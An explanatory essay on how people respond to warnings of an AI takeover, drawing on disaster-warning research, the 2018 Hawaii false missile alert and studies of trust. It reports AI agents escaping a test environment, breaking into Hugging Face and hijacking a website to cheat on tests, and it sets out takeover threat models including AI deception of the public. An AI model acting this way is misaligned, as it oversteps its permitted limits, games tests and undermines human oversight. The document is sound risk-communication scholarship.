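# How the public reacts to warnings of an AI takeover: trust, broadcasts, panic and complacency

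## What an announced machine takeover means and what evidence there is

On 9 September 2026 Victoria Derbyshire, a presenter of the BBC news programme *Newsnight*, asked the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton whether there was more than a 10 per cent chance that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill all humans within a decade. Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, replied that nobody knows how to estimate this but that 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). Derbyshire responded, "Wow, oh my God."

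Films have taught most people to expect crowds to run when an AI takeover is announced. SmarterArticles' blog essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes the opposite reaction, in which someone hears the news while loading the dishwasher, mentions it to whoever is in the room, and within the hour asks a chatbot to draft an email. No AI takeover has happened, so the evidence comes from decades of research on how people respond to warnings of other dangers, a growing number of opinion polls about AI, some experiments, and the events of 2026, when warnings from inside the AI companies reached a mass audience.

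### Forecasts, disclosures and alarms

The word "warning" covers messages that ask very different things of the people who hear them.

A *takeover forecast* is a public claim that AI systems may in future escape human control, with or without a date or a probability. Hinton was responding to one from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher. The day before the broadcast, Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and had written on the social network X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Some forecasts are vaguer. Later that autumn Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, warned that humanity may lose control of self-improving AI, but his post, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, gave no probability.

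An *incident disclosure* is a public report that AI systems have already acted outside their permitted limits, short of a takeover. In July 2026 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) describes both that breach and another uncovered by the news agency Reuters, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a communally edited German website and used it as a base for cheating in tests. The victim of such an incident can confirm what happened, and the episode is usually over by the time the public hears of it. Forecasters still rely on these episodes, and Coxon called events like the Hugging Face attack "warning shots".

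A *takeover alarm* is a public message that an AI takeover is under way. No genuine one has ever gone out, and the closest thing in broadcasting is a 1938 radio play about Martians. An example would be an emergency text to every phone in a country, stating that AI systems have seized the power grid and that the government cannot shut them down. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, has a six-step scale for loss of control over AI. The top step, Level 5, is a "fundamental compromise of control mechanisms" with "corrective measures ineffective", which is much like the situation in that text.

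Coxon gave a forecast rather than an alarm. "Right now there's no risk of extinction," he told CNN, as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He thought the worst that current models could do was hack into something and damage infrastructure. The difference matters because a forecast gives people months or years to vote, campaign, change jobs or forget about it, while an alarm gives them minutes or hours, and it is far from clear what an ordinary person should do in that time.

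### What researchers mean by a takeover

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, defines takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. This excludes a group of humans using AI to seize power for themselves, and a world that AI has made too complicated for anyone to steer, though both would be bad. He uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of aims, such as money.

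Bales then separates three conditions people could be in after a takeover. Under *domination*, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise would not. Under *incapacitation*, people lose the ability to build a decent life, for instance to get food and shelter or to form social ties. *Disenfranchisement* means that humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation. Extinction would also disenfranchise people, but people could be disenfranchised and still be alive, perhaps even comfortable. Hinton and Derbyshire were talking about death, while Wang was talking about control. Audiences may well not notice the difference, and pollsters do not always ask about it.

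The argument that machines might take over is that future systems may outperform people in many fields, exist in great numbers, and sit inside military and economic systems, and that some will pursue goals. Since money and influence help with nearly any goal, many of these systems would try to get them, and nobody has yet solved the technical problem of making sure the goals are ones we would want. Bales considers even the most detailed versions of this argument far from decisive, and he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. He also cites Yann LeCun, one of the most decorated researchers in the field, who calls the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous".

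*Loss of control* is a broader and less precise term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) say control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. They also cite a scheme with three degrees: *deviation* (minor and easy to stop), *bounded* loss of control (severe, but people can still interrupt it) and *strict* loss of control (severe and very hard to interrupt). An AI policy practitioner interviewed in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) complained of a "very wide spectrum" of meanings. Taken literally, the term includes a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails.

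Humans can also lose control of AI without any machine intending it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes adversarial cases, in which a system sets out to undermine human control, from accidental ones, such as many AI systems interacting faster than any overseer can intervene. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related point that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. A takeover in Bales's sense is a severe adversarial case. In a headline, "loss of control" could mean such a takeover or something as minor as a failed content filter.

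The Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to emerge gradually, with AI models exerting influence across social, economic and decision-making domains. If that is right, there may be no obvious moment to issue a warning, and officials could argue for weeks over whether humans had lost control.

Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of eight properties relevant to loss of control, including strategic deception and the ability of a system to copy itself to new machines, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Most of the tests took place in artificial settings, and the systems date from mid-2025 or earlier. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* found early signs of the relevant capabilities, though not at levels that would enable loss of control. Neither assessment covers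 the July breach. So, unlike with a flood alert, the public hears warnings that specialists can neither confirm nor dismiss.

### Takeover forecasts before 2026

Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that has given up machinery for fear that machines would evolve past their makers. As Gruetzemacher notes, the machines in the book never take control, but Alan Turing cited it when he raised the prospect of machines doing so, in a piece published only after his death. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 about machines that pursue a purpose faster than we can interrupt them. Five years later the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".

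Few people outside universities read Wiener or Good, but far more saw the fiction. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers wipe out nearly all of humanity. *The Terminator* (1984) set the image of a machine takeover that people still have. Coxon made the comparison himself when he said that the development of AI "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator'". The remark became part of the headline summary of CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill* (2026).

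Modern forecasts of an AI takeover start with *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a system far more capable than humans could gain a decisive advantage over them and that its makers might get only one chance to set its goals. Stephen Hawking gave similar warnings in interviews that year. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) broke the worry into a chain of premises, each conditional on the ones before. One premise is that AI systems will cause more than a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power in unintended ways. A later one is that this will grow into "permanently disempowering ~all of humanity", so a reader can accept the first without accepting the second.

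In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of prominent AI scientists and other notable figures signed it, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*. Hinton left Google that year so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a near-certain forecast with one condition and no date.

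The message was already old by the time of the *Newsnight* interview. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation caused such a stir when the claims were "nothing new", and he argues that the AI industry has spent years training the public to react as Derbyshire did. His first point is worth taking seriously even if one rejects the second. The audience of September 2026 had grown up with the story, so its reaction is a poor guide to how people would respond if they had never heard it.

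Earlier warnings had come from people such as Butler, a satirist, and Good, a mathematician speculating about machines that did not exist. Coxon had helped build the systems he was warning about. He also gave a deadline, so people could see if his forecast failed, which was not possible with Bostrom's.

### Trust, panic and complacency

Whether people act on a warning depends partly on trust, and survey researchers measure two kinds separately. *Social trust*, or generalised trust, is the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. For decades the World Values Survey and similar studies have measured it by asking, in much the same words, whether, generally speaking, "most people can be trusted" or "you need to be very careful in dealing with people". A country's score is the share who pick the first answer. The measure is crude because respondents decide for themselves who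 "most people" are, and someone from a small village may be picturing the neighbours. *Institutional trust* is confidence in particular bodies, such as a government, a broadcaster or an AI company, and pollsters ask about one body at a time.

Social trust and institutional trust can differ in the same person, who may be sure that the neighbours would help in an emergency and equally sure that the ministry would lie about it. After an announcement, institutional trust plausibly affects whether people believe the message, while social trust affects what they expect everyone else to do once they believe it.

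*Panic* means fleeing or otherwise protecting oneself out of acute fear, without regard for other people. Journalists use the word far more loosely. Ball writes of "the current panic" over AI, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes the AI laboratories as "in full panic", meaning that executives are worried about public opinion. Neither article describes anyone fleeing. Derbyshire was plainly shaken, but she responded with a sensible request for information. The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire's eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026) reproduces the exchange, in which she immediately asks how AI could kill everyone and whether Hinton could give one example.

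People use *complacency* as an accusation as well as a description, which makes it harder to define. Here it means that someone accepts that a danger is serious and has a useful action within reach, but does not take it. A woman who thinks Hinton is wrong about the danger and does nothing is unconvinced rather than complacent. Her husband, who thinks Hinton is right but can't think of anything to do about it, lacks what psychologists call *efficacy*, the belief that a protective action exists, works and is within one's power. Their behavior alone would not distinguish either of them from a complacent person.

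### What each kind of evidence can show

Polls are the only evidence that covers whole populations. They measure how many people will agree with a statement somebody else has written, when agreeing requires nothing more of them. In an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, reported by SmarterArticles, 53 per cent of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, but the figure doesn't show what any of them did next. The wording of a question also affects what the answers mean. In November 2026 a Russian poll asked 1,800 adults whether fears that AI could slip out of human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reported in its headline that most Russians called the threat real. But people can think a fear justified without expecting the event, just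 as they can reasonably fear house fires without expecting one. Polls also reveal little about *salience*, meaning how readily people name a problem without a prompt or rank it above others.

Experiments can isolate the effect of a warning. Researchers randomly assign people to read a warning or some neutral text, so any systematic difference between the groups afterwards comes from the warning. But the setting is unrealistic because participants know they are in a study, read for only a few minutes, and usually give an immediate rating of their worry or their support for some policy. The most relevant experiment would be unethical, since no university would let a researcher convince people that machines were seizing the country that afternoon. Experimental findings therefore concern forecasts and disclosures.

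Historical analogues are the closest evidence to a real takeover alarm. People have received false missile alerts, heard fictional invasions on the radio, lived near damaged reactors and waited for prophecies that failed, and there are records of what some of them did when, as far as they knew, the stakes were real. These records are flawed because newspapers reported people who ran into the street and ignored those who stayed in listening to the radio, and interviewers often arrived weeks later. The larger problem is that a takeover may differ from these events. A missile alert implies a shelter, a time limit and eventually an all-clear, while a takeover might offer none of these. Unlike an earthquake, an AI might also interfere with the warnings, for example by sending messages telling everyone to stay where they are, since the *International AI Safety Report* lists deception and persuasion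 among the capabilities relevant to loss of control.

The 2026 warnings were about AI, came from real insiders and played out in public, but the reaction to them is the hardest evidence to interpret. Axios counted 142 million views of Coxon's warning on X, but a view means only that the post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for dozens. The Poke selected seven replies to the *Newsnight* clip, several from journalists and one from an account with a pause symbol in its name. People who were indifferent left no replies to select. There is also no comparison group to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the Hugging Face breach and the approaching American elections. The public heard only forecasts and disclosures that September, not an alarm that a takeover was under way. Polls, experiments and the public reaction that month can be checked against one another as evidence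 of how people respond to forecasts. The only evidence of how they would respond to an alarm comes from analogues, and in none of those could the danger itself respond to people.

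## How people get from hearing a warning to acting on it

When a river town gets a flood warning, some households leave within the hour, some call a relative to ask about it, and some carry on with what they were doing. Social scientists began studying these differences in the 1950s, and by 1990 there were about 200 publications on how the public responds to warnings. Mileti and Sorensen (1990) reviewed them for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* and described a *warning response process* that most people go through. People hear a warning, work out what it means, decide whether to believe it and whether it concerns them, and then decide what to do. Throughout, they check the warning with other people and other sources.

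*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) describes a later version of the same idea that divides the decision into more stages. People ask in turn whether the threat is real, whether they need protection from it, what they could do, which option is best, and whether they have to act now. Someone who can't answer one of these questions usually looks for more information before going on to the next. Lindell and Perry also stress that the outcome depends on what people think of the possible actions and of the authorities, news media, companies and neighbours involved, as well as on how they see the threat.

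### What helps or blocks each step

People can miss a warning even after it is issued. When a tornado threatened Saragosa, Texas, an English-language radio station broadcast the warning, and residents who listened to Spanish-language stations missed it. Other people are within range but have stopped paying attention, as many do when a television is always on. Mileti and Sorensen found that more people hear a warning when officials use several channels at once. Warnings also spread through friends and relatives, so people who have few local ties or are away from home are less likely to hear them.

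*Understanding* here means whatever sense a person makes of the message, which may not be what the sender intended. One resident hears "flood" and pictures a wall of water, while another pictures ankle-deep water. Some people take a 50 per cent chance to mean near certainty, and others take it to mean unlikely. Technical terms cause trouble too. Lindell and Perry give the example of "millirem", a unit of radiation dose, which many of the people at risk will not know.

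People are more likely to believe a warning that gives the place, the time, the nature of the danger and what to do about it, particularly if they hear it several times and no other warning contradicts it. Visible signs also help, such as heavy rain before a flood or a neighbour loading the car. Radiation and some toxic chemicals give no such signs, so belief depends heavily on how much people trust the source. Officials often worry that earlier false alarms will make people doubt a new warning, but Mileti and Sorensen found little evidence for this. A more ordinary obstacle is that people tend to assume things are normal despite evidence that they aren't.

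Someone can believe that a flood is coming and still fail to *personalise* the warning, expecting the water to stop at the next street. Parents are more likely to take a warning seriously because they are responsible for somebody else. People who live close to the danger also tend to think it threatens them, but Lindell and Perry point out that residents are often poor at judging whether their home is in a risk area.

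A person who accepts a warning still needs something to do. Carrying on as normal is nearly always an option, so a protective action has to seem better than that. Vague advice makes the two hard to compare. When a water supply is contaminated, for example, officials often tell people to boil their drinking water without saying whether they should also boil water for making ice, brushing teeth or washing vegetables. People's opinions of the action can matter more than their opinions of the danger. In telephone surveys of 400 residents near petrochemical plants in each of four years between 1995 and 2012, people's views of the protective actions and of what others expected them to do predicted their decisions, but their perception of the threat did not.

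A family that has firmly decided to leave may still be unable to, because it has no car or one parent has taken it to work. In sudden disasters, separated families rarely evacuate until they have found one another or agreed where to meet. Mileti and Sorensen mention households that delay leaving because a pet is missing.

They don't claim that everyone follows the steps in order. Their examples include a teenager who evacuated to skip school and party with friends in another town, and an older woman who left only because her daughter insisted. They also warn that nobody had tested the whole sequence, which they assembled from studies that each measured a few parts of it, many using simple correlations from a single disaster. More than two decades later, Lindell and Perry still described some components of their model as largely untested. They expected some factors to affect behavior only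 through others, as when experience of a hazard makes people see more risk and so prepare, but the few studies that checked found this only partly true. The sequence is more useful as a list of places where a warning can fail than as a proven account of how people respond.

### Milling, and why people who believe still wait

Most people first respond to a warning by checking it, and Mileti and Sorensen suspect that this is often their second and third response too. Disaster researchers call this *milling*. People ring relatives, change channels and look out of the window to see what the neighbours are doing. Milling is the main reason telephone lines jam after an emergency warning. People who have just received a warning usually have too little information, especially if the danger is rare or unfamiliar, yet officials sometimes keep warnings short for fear of overwhelming the public.

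People do more milling, or checking a warning before acting on it, when they feel personally at risk and when they think they have time. Milling can therefore be a sign that someone takes the warning seriously, though it can look like disbelief. People check less when the original warning was detailed, when officials repeated it often, and when they already knew about the hazard.

Checking a warning can increase the number of people who follow its advice, but it always delays them. If the warning is ambiguous, Lindell and Perry write, people can keep alternating between looking for information and thinking about it until it is too late to act. An extremely credible or powerful source can sometimes get people to leave at once without explanation, but few sources have that authority.

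Time pressure affects how often people look for more information. In one study that Lindell and Perry cite, half the respondents facing an imminent threat checked the news at least once an hour. After the first eruptions of Mount St Helens in 1980, residents knew where the danger was but not when it would strike, and many checked the radio four or more times a day. When a general awareness campaign names no place or date, people mostly stop looking for answers and follow the subject passively if it comes up.

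People also wait because leaving home takes money and effort they would rather spend on something else, so they hold off until the threat seems close enough to justify the disruption. Many use the time to protect their property. In hurricanes, people who intend to leave often wait until the last minute and forget that bad weather and traffic will slow them down. Households also need time to decide and time to pack, though the two can overlap, with one person on the phone while another packs. As of 2012, Lindell and Perry could find no research on how long deciding takes.

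### A worked example

Most people can fail to act on a warning even when at least half of those who reach each step go on to the next. As a hypothetical example, suppose 90 per cent of a population receive a warning, 80 per cent of those understand it, 60 per cent of those believe it, 50 per cent of the believers think it concerns them, and 50 per cent of that group know what to do and do it. Multiplying gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.108, so about 11 per cent of the population act.

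| Step | Share who get through it (invented) | People left out of 1,000 | Number acting if this share rises by 10 points | Number acting if everyone gets through it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive | 90% | 900 | 120 | 120 |
| Understand | 80% | 720 | 122 | 135 |
| Believe | 60% | 432 | 126 | 180 |
| Think it concerns them | 50% | 216 | 130 | 216 |
| Know what to do, and do it | 50% | 108 | 130 | 216 |

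The weakest steps offer the most room for improvement. If the authorities bought enough sirens to reach everyone, 12 more people in every 1,000 would act. If everyone who felt at risk knew what to do, the number acting would double. Because the proportions are multiplied together, one very low figure can keep the total low even when the others are high. If the figure in the last row were only 2 per cent, about four people in 1,000 would act, however good the sirens were.

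In practice the steps are not independent, so changing one figure alone is artificial. Clear instructions, for example, also make a warning more believable. If better instructions raised the last figure from 50 to 80 per cent and nothing else changed, 173 people in 1,000 would act. If they also raised belief from 60 to 75 per cent, 216 would. The effect can run the other way, since people who are hard to persuade that a danger is real may also be hard to persuade that it concerns them. The chain also leaves out everyone who acts without completing it, such as the older woman whose daughter insisted. The table has no row for confirmation because people seek it at every stage.

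### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

Shortly after eight o'clock on a Saturday morning, phones across Hawaii displayed this message in capital letters: "Ballistic missile threat inbound to Hawaii. Seek immediate shelter. This is not a drill." Television and radio stations carried an alert too. An employee of the state's emergency management agency had mistaken a drill for an attack, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones. North Korea had been testing long-range missiles, and a month earlier Hawaii had tested its nuclear attack siren for the first time in more than 30 years. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) summarises some of the earlier research on phone alerts, but researchers rarely get to study people who think they may have only minutes to live.

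The alert did well at the early steps. It reached people who had no radio or television on, and its first sentence was hard to misread. The second sentence was harder to follow because it didn't indicate what would count as shelter from a missile. The television version was more helpful because, unlike the phone message, it included advice to stay away from windows and, for drivers, to pull over and get inside a building or lie on the floor.

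Far fewer people believed the Hawaii alert than its wording might suggest. Of the 418 people Ling and Oppegaard questioned for *This Is Not a Drill* (2021), 28 per cent had believed it at first, 27 per cent had not, and 45 per cent had been unsure. The state had not authorised its sirens, and some residents discounted the alert because they heard none and saw nothing about it on the news. But sirens did seem to go off in some places, and people there took them as confirmation. Personalising the warning was easier, since anyone reading it in Hawaii was in the area it named.

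Most people then checked the alert against other sources. In Ling and Oppegaard's survey, only 27 per cent consulted no other source. DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues analysed residents' accounts of the morning in *Death was not in the agenda for the day* (2019) and also found that people looked for further information and watched what others did. Most of their respondents did not seek shelter immediately but looked to major news outlets and social media to corroborate the alert, according to a summary of the research reposted by Progressive Charlestown as *Don't panic* (2019). The University of Georgia, where DeYoung worked, quotes her in its own *Don't panic* as saying that people "wanted multiple cues to validate the warning".

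Checking the alert was difficult because so many people were trying at once. Many emergency calls failed to connect, and wireless data services jammed. The first widely seen denial came about 12 minutes after the alert, when Tulsi Gabbard, one of Hawaii's members of Congress, posted on Twitter that it was a false alarm. Sixteen per cent of DeYoung's respondents saw and shared the post. DeYoung told Hawaiʻi Public Radio that people who followed social media passed the news on to those around them.

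A missile from North Korea would have left roughly 12 to 15 minutes of warning, so anyone who spent 15 minutes checking whether the warning was real would still have been checking when the missile landed. But in this case there was no missile, and people found that out by checking, so it's hard to call checking a mistake.

In another set of interview statements from residents, 136 people, a majority of those interviewed, described some protective action. Many acted within minutes, but much of what they did would not have helped against a missile, so the count does not contradict DeYoung's finding. Forty-three tried to shelter in the building they were in. Another 23 called or texted people to alert them, 22 did so to express their feelings, 17 packed emergency items and 16 gathered their families. About 64 seem not to have tried to verify the alert at all.

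Several people got stuck deciding what to do. Students at the University of Hawaii went to the marked fallout shelters on campus, found them locked and went into classrooms. A man on a golf course thought that escape was impossible, so he stayed where he was and recorded a final message to his family. He took the alert seriously and had no doubt that it concerned him, so in the invented example he would drop out at the last step. DeYoung's team also recorded fatalism among other residents during the alert.

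Social media posts give a more immediate picture because people wrote them before they knew the outcome. Murthy, Krishna and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found 127,125 Twitter posts about the alert from that day (*Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, 2019). They excluded 69,151 reposts and 43,444 quote posts and read the remaining 14,530, of which 5,880 were from the 38 minutes before the correction and 8,650 from the 38 minutes after it.

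In the first period the researchers found four themes. People tried to understand the alert, passed it on, asked whether it was real, and expressed shock or fear. In the second period people were still sharing information and still upset, but three new themes appeared. People blamed the agency, especially for taking so long. Some asked how they could trust the next alert, and others complained that they had not known how to take shelter. One described running around a hotel room with a friend, not knowing how to shelter from a missile.

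Murthy and colleagues reported the themes without counting how many posts belonged to each, so the study can't show whether fear was more common than checking. They also searched by words such as "ballistic" and "shelter" rather than by location, so some of the people posting may have been thousands of miles away. They excluded reposts of other people's messages, which made up nearly nine in ten of the total. Reposting of this kind is roughly what milling looks like on a social network.

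Hawaii also shows a weakness in the invented chain, which assumes people either believe a warning or don't. The largest group in Ling and Oppegaard's survey was unsure, and unsure people can still move away from the windows just in case.

### Takeover forecasts and incident disclosures

Mileti and Sorensen were writing about storms, floods and chemical leaks, so their steps apply to AI only by analogy. A takeover forecast can reach people, as Jacob Coxon's did in September 2026, but Lindell and Perry distinguish being exposed to a message from paying attention to it. It is less clear that people would understand the forecast. If they can't agree on what a 50 per cent chance of a flood means, they are unlikely to agree on what Geoffrey Hinton means by a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone.

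Disclosures and forecasts differ most in how easily people can believe them. A victim may be able to confirm a disclosure. With a forecast, as with radiation, people can't detect the danger themselves and must rely on experts, and experts on AI takeover contradict one another in public.

The disclosure loses its advantage at the next step, when people decide whether the warning applies to them. Most people have no reason to use Hugging Face, so when they heard that OpenAI's agents had broken into it, it would have been natural to conclude that this was Hugging Face's problem. A forecast of human extinction includes everybody, but it lacks the details, such as a street and an hour, that lead people to see themselves as the target of a flood warning.

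People usually check a warning by looking at what their neighbours are doing. Those who check a forecast of an AI takeover this way will mostly be reassured, because their neighbours are going to work and no one is preparing to leave. The neighbours may be equally worried and watching them in turn. When a forecast has no deadline, Lindell and Perry would expect people to monitor the threat passively, following the subject when it is in the news, until it is imminent or a disaster strikes.

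The last step is the most likely to fail. A woman who believes Coxon completely can write to a politician, join a campaign or stop using a chatbot, but none of these protects her household as driving to higher ground would in a flood. Her situation is close to the version of the invented example in which 2 per cent know what to do. A disclosure sometimes allows a small practical response, such as changing the password on an account with the victim, but that addresses only the incident, not the larger danger.

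Lindell and Perry also apply their model to slow hazards, where people decide whether to buy insurance or bolt a house to its foundations, which is a better comparison for a forecast of AI takeover than evacuation is. They mention an earthquake prediction of a 67 per cent chance within 30 years, which is similar to a warning about AI "by the end of the decade", and note that people procrastinate even more over such hazards than they do before hurricanes. They report that people prepare more if everyday events often remind them of the hazard and if they think protecting themselves is their own responsibility. Both conditions seem likely to be weak for AI. Many people see a chatbot every day, but they mostly associate it with routine tasks such as email. People can also reasonably think that preventing a takeover is a job for governments and the companies that build the systems.

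The model can apply to hazards that people built. *The social psychology of public response to warnings* (Mileti and Peek, 2000) applies it to nuclear power plant accidents, where the danger is invisible and comes from a particular operator. But a takeover warning might not be able to specify a zone and how the people inside it should protect themselves, as a reactor warning can. Lindell and Perry also assume that people will go back to normal when it's safe, which a takeover might never allow.

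A more basic difficulty is that no one has an agreed list of what an ordinary person should do on hearing a takeover forecast, so researchers can't count how many people responded correctly. Flood researchers know the right response was to leave, so they can count how many people did and treat the rest as a failure of the warning.

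## Who is believed: trust in experts, companies, governments and other people

People can't check a takeover forecast themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe. Most people who know the AI systems well work or have worked for the companies that sell them.

### How people judge a source

People may doubt a speaker because they think he doesn't know the answer, or because they think he has a motive for not giving it. *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model* (Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher, 2003) builds a theory of risk communication on this distinction and applies it to electromagnetic fields. In this theory, people trust someone's motives, including honesty and fairness, when that person seems to share their values. They trust someone's competence, including knowledge and skill, when that person has performed well before. Most of the studies reviewed in *Trust in Risk Management* (Earle,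 2010) fitted a division of this kind at least in part. Risk researchers often call trust in motives "social trust", but they mean trust in a particular official or company, not in strangers generally.

Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, tested the theory on 152 students at University College London. Each student estimated the yearly risk of death from activities such as hang-gliding, mining and smoking, with advice from a government agency and a consumer organisation. One adviser's figures were typically about 5 per cent out and the other's about 20 per cent. For the first 16 activities the students saw the right answer after each estimate, so they could learn which adviser was better. For the next 16 they had to rely on what they had learned. The students had also said whether they agreed with five statements, such as "money matters more than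 most things". The researchers then told each student that one adviser had given the same five answers as the student and the other had given the opposite ones.

The students leaned towards the more accurate adviser and towards the one who shared their values, and neither effect depended on the other. An adviser who agreed with a student about politics and money was therefore more persuasive on the unrelated subject of hang-gliding. Advisers of the student's own sex and age group also had an advantage.

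In their estimates, the students gave the better adviser a weight of about 0.6, where 0.5 means relying equally on both. Someone who knew how accurate each adviser was would have minimized error by giving the better one about 0.94. The students had little time to learn, but they treated a very good adviser and a mediocre one as nearly equal. When they rated their trust in words, they distinguished even less between the two. A poll about trust may therefore miss differences that affect what people do.

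Trust is also linked to how dangerous something seems. *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception* (Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth, 2000) surveyed University of Zürich students about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. It found that shared values were associated with trust, and that students with more trust saw larger benefits and smaller risks. According to *Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model*, the strength of the link depends on how morally important people think the issue is and how much they think they know about it. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, notes that most of the evidence comes from surveys, which can't easily show whether trust makes people see less danger or whether seeing less danger makes people more trusting.

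### Why trust is easier to lose than to gain

The psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) is the best-known demonstration that bad news affects trust much more than good news. Slovic asked 103 college students to imagine living near a large nuclear power plant and to rate how much each of 45 invented news items would raise or lower their trust in its management. The good news included careful selection and training of staff, and the bad news included officials covering up safety problems. The only good news that made a substantial difference was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had gained the legal power to shut the plant down.

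Slovic suggested several reasons why trust is easier to lose than to gain. People notice an accident or a lie because it is a definite event, while a year of safe operation goes mostly unnoticed. Even when people notice both good and bad news, the bad news carries more weight, and they tend to find its sources more credible. Distrust also persists because people avoid those they distrust and so never have the experiences that might change their minds.

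Slovic's finding that bad news lowers trust more than good news raises it depends partly on which news items he chose, since a cover-up is more dramatic than a training programme. Later studies have found this asymmetry in some conditions and not in others. Two surveys reported in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) showed that the effect of news on trust depended on people's existing trust in the nuclear or food industry as well as on whether the news was good or bad.

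Zhu, Yao and Jiang (2023), in *Vulnerability or resilience?*, compared how trust changes when people experience a betrayal and when they only read about one. In the first experiment, 138 Chinese students could take 10 yuan for certain or let a partner choose between giving both players 15 yuan and keeping 22 while leaving the student 8. The partner was in fact a computer program. The students learned what the partner had chosen and played again. Their willingness to rely on the partner fell by 1.32 points on a nine-point scale after a betrayal and rose by only 0.40 after fair treatment. When a lottery made the same decision, bad and good outcomes had effects of similar size. The asymmetry disappeared in a second experiment, in which 148 students read about the partner's behavior instead of experiencing it. The groups were small, and the main result of the first experiment only just reached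 the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Most people learn about AI companies' failures secondhand. They read about the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI's agents did nothing to them personally. Going by Zhu and colleagues' results, such news might damage trust less than Slovic's ratings suggest. Hugging Face's own staff and users would have more reason to react like the betrayed students.

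### When trust protects people and when it endangers them

Trust in the authorities makes people more likely to do what they ask. The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers an unusual chance to measure this, because many governments issued stay-at-home instructions within a few weeks of one another. *Trust and compliance to public health policies in times of COVID-19* (Bargain and Aminjonov, 2020) combined data on people's movements in European regions with pre-pandemic surveys of trust in politicians. After the lockdown announcements, people in high-trust regions cut their non-essential trips significantly more than people in low-trust regions, and the gap was larger where the rules were stricter.

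*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) compared 177 countries between January 2020 and September 2021. Countries with more trust in government had fewer infections, and so did countries where more people trusted one another. The study estimated that, if these links were causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13 per cent (uncertainty range 6 to 18 per cent). Doing the same for trust between people would have reduced them by about 40 per cent (24 to 51 per cent).

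*The trouble with trust* (Elgar, Stefaniak and Wohl, 2020) examined COVID-19 deaths in 84 countries during the 30 days after each country's tenth death. Countries with more confidence in state institutions tended to have fewer deaths, as one would expect, but countries with more social trust tended to have more. The second result is surprising because staying at home is a sacrifice that protects others only if many people make it, so people who expect strangers to cheat have less reason to stay home. The paper suggests that people who trust and belong to groups may find it harder to keep their distance from others.

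The two studies cover different periods and outcomes, so both could be right. People who trust one another may keep meeting until they understand the danger, then cooperate better. But both studies compare whole countries, and trusting countries differ from distrustful ones in many other ways, so the 40 per cent figure is at best an upper estimate. The benefit of institutional trust is smaller but appears in both studies.

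Trust can also make people less careful. *Emotions, Trust, and Perceived Risk* (Terpstra, 2011) surveyed residents of two Dutch coastal communities (169 and 244 people) and a river area about their experience of floods, their trust in public flood protection and whether they intended to prepare. *Trust in authorities becomes particularly important when it comes to risk preparedness*, a summary by CARISMAND, a European project on culture and disasters, reports Terpstra's finding that people who trusted the flood defences thought floods less likely and less severe, and so were less willing to protect themselves. A German study found the same pattern. Their reluctance may be reasonable, since the Dutch defences are very good and sandbags cost money, but it leaves people exposed if the defences fail.

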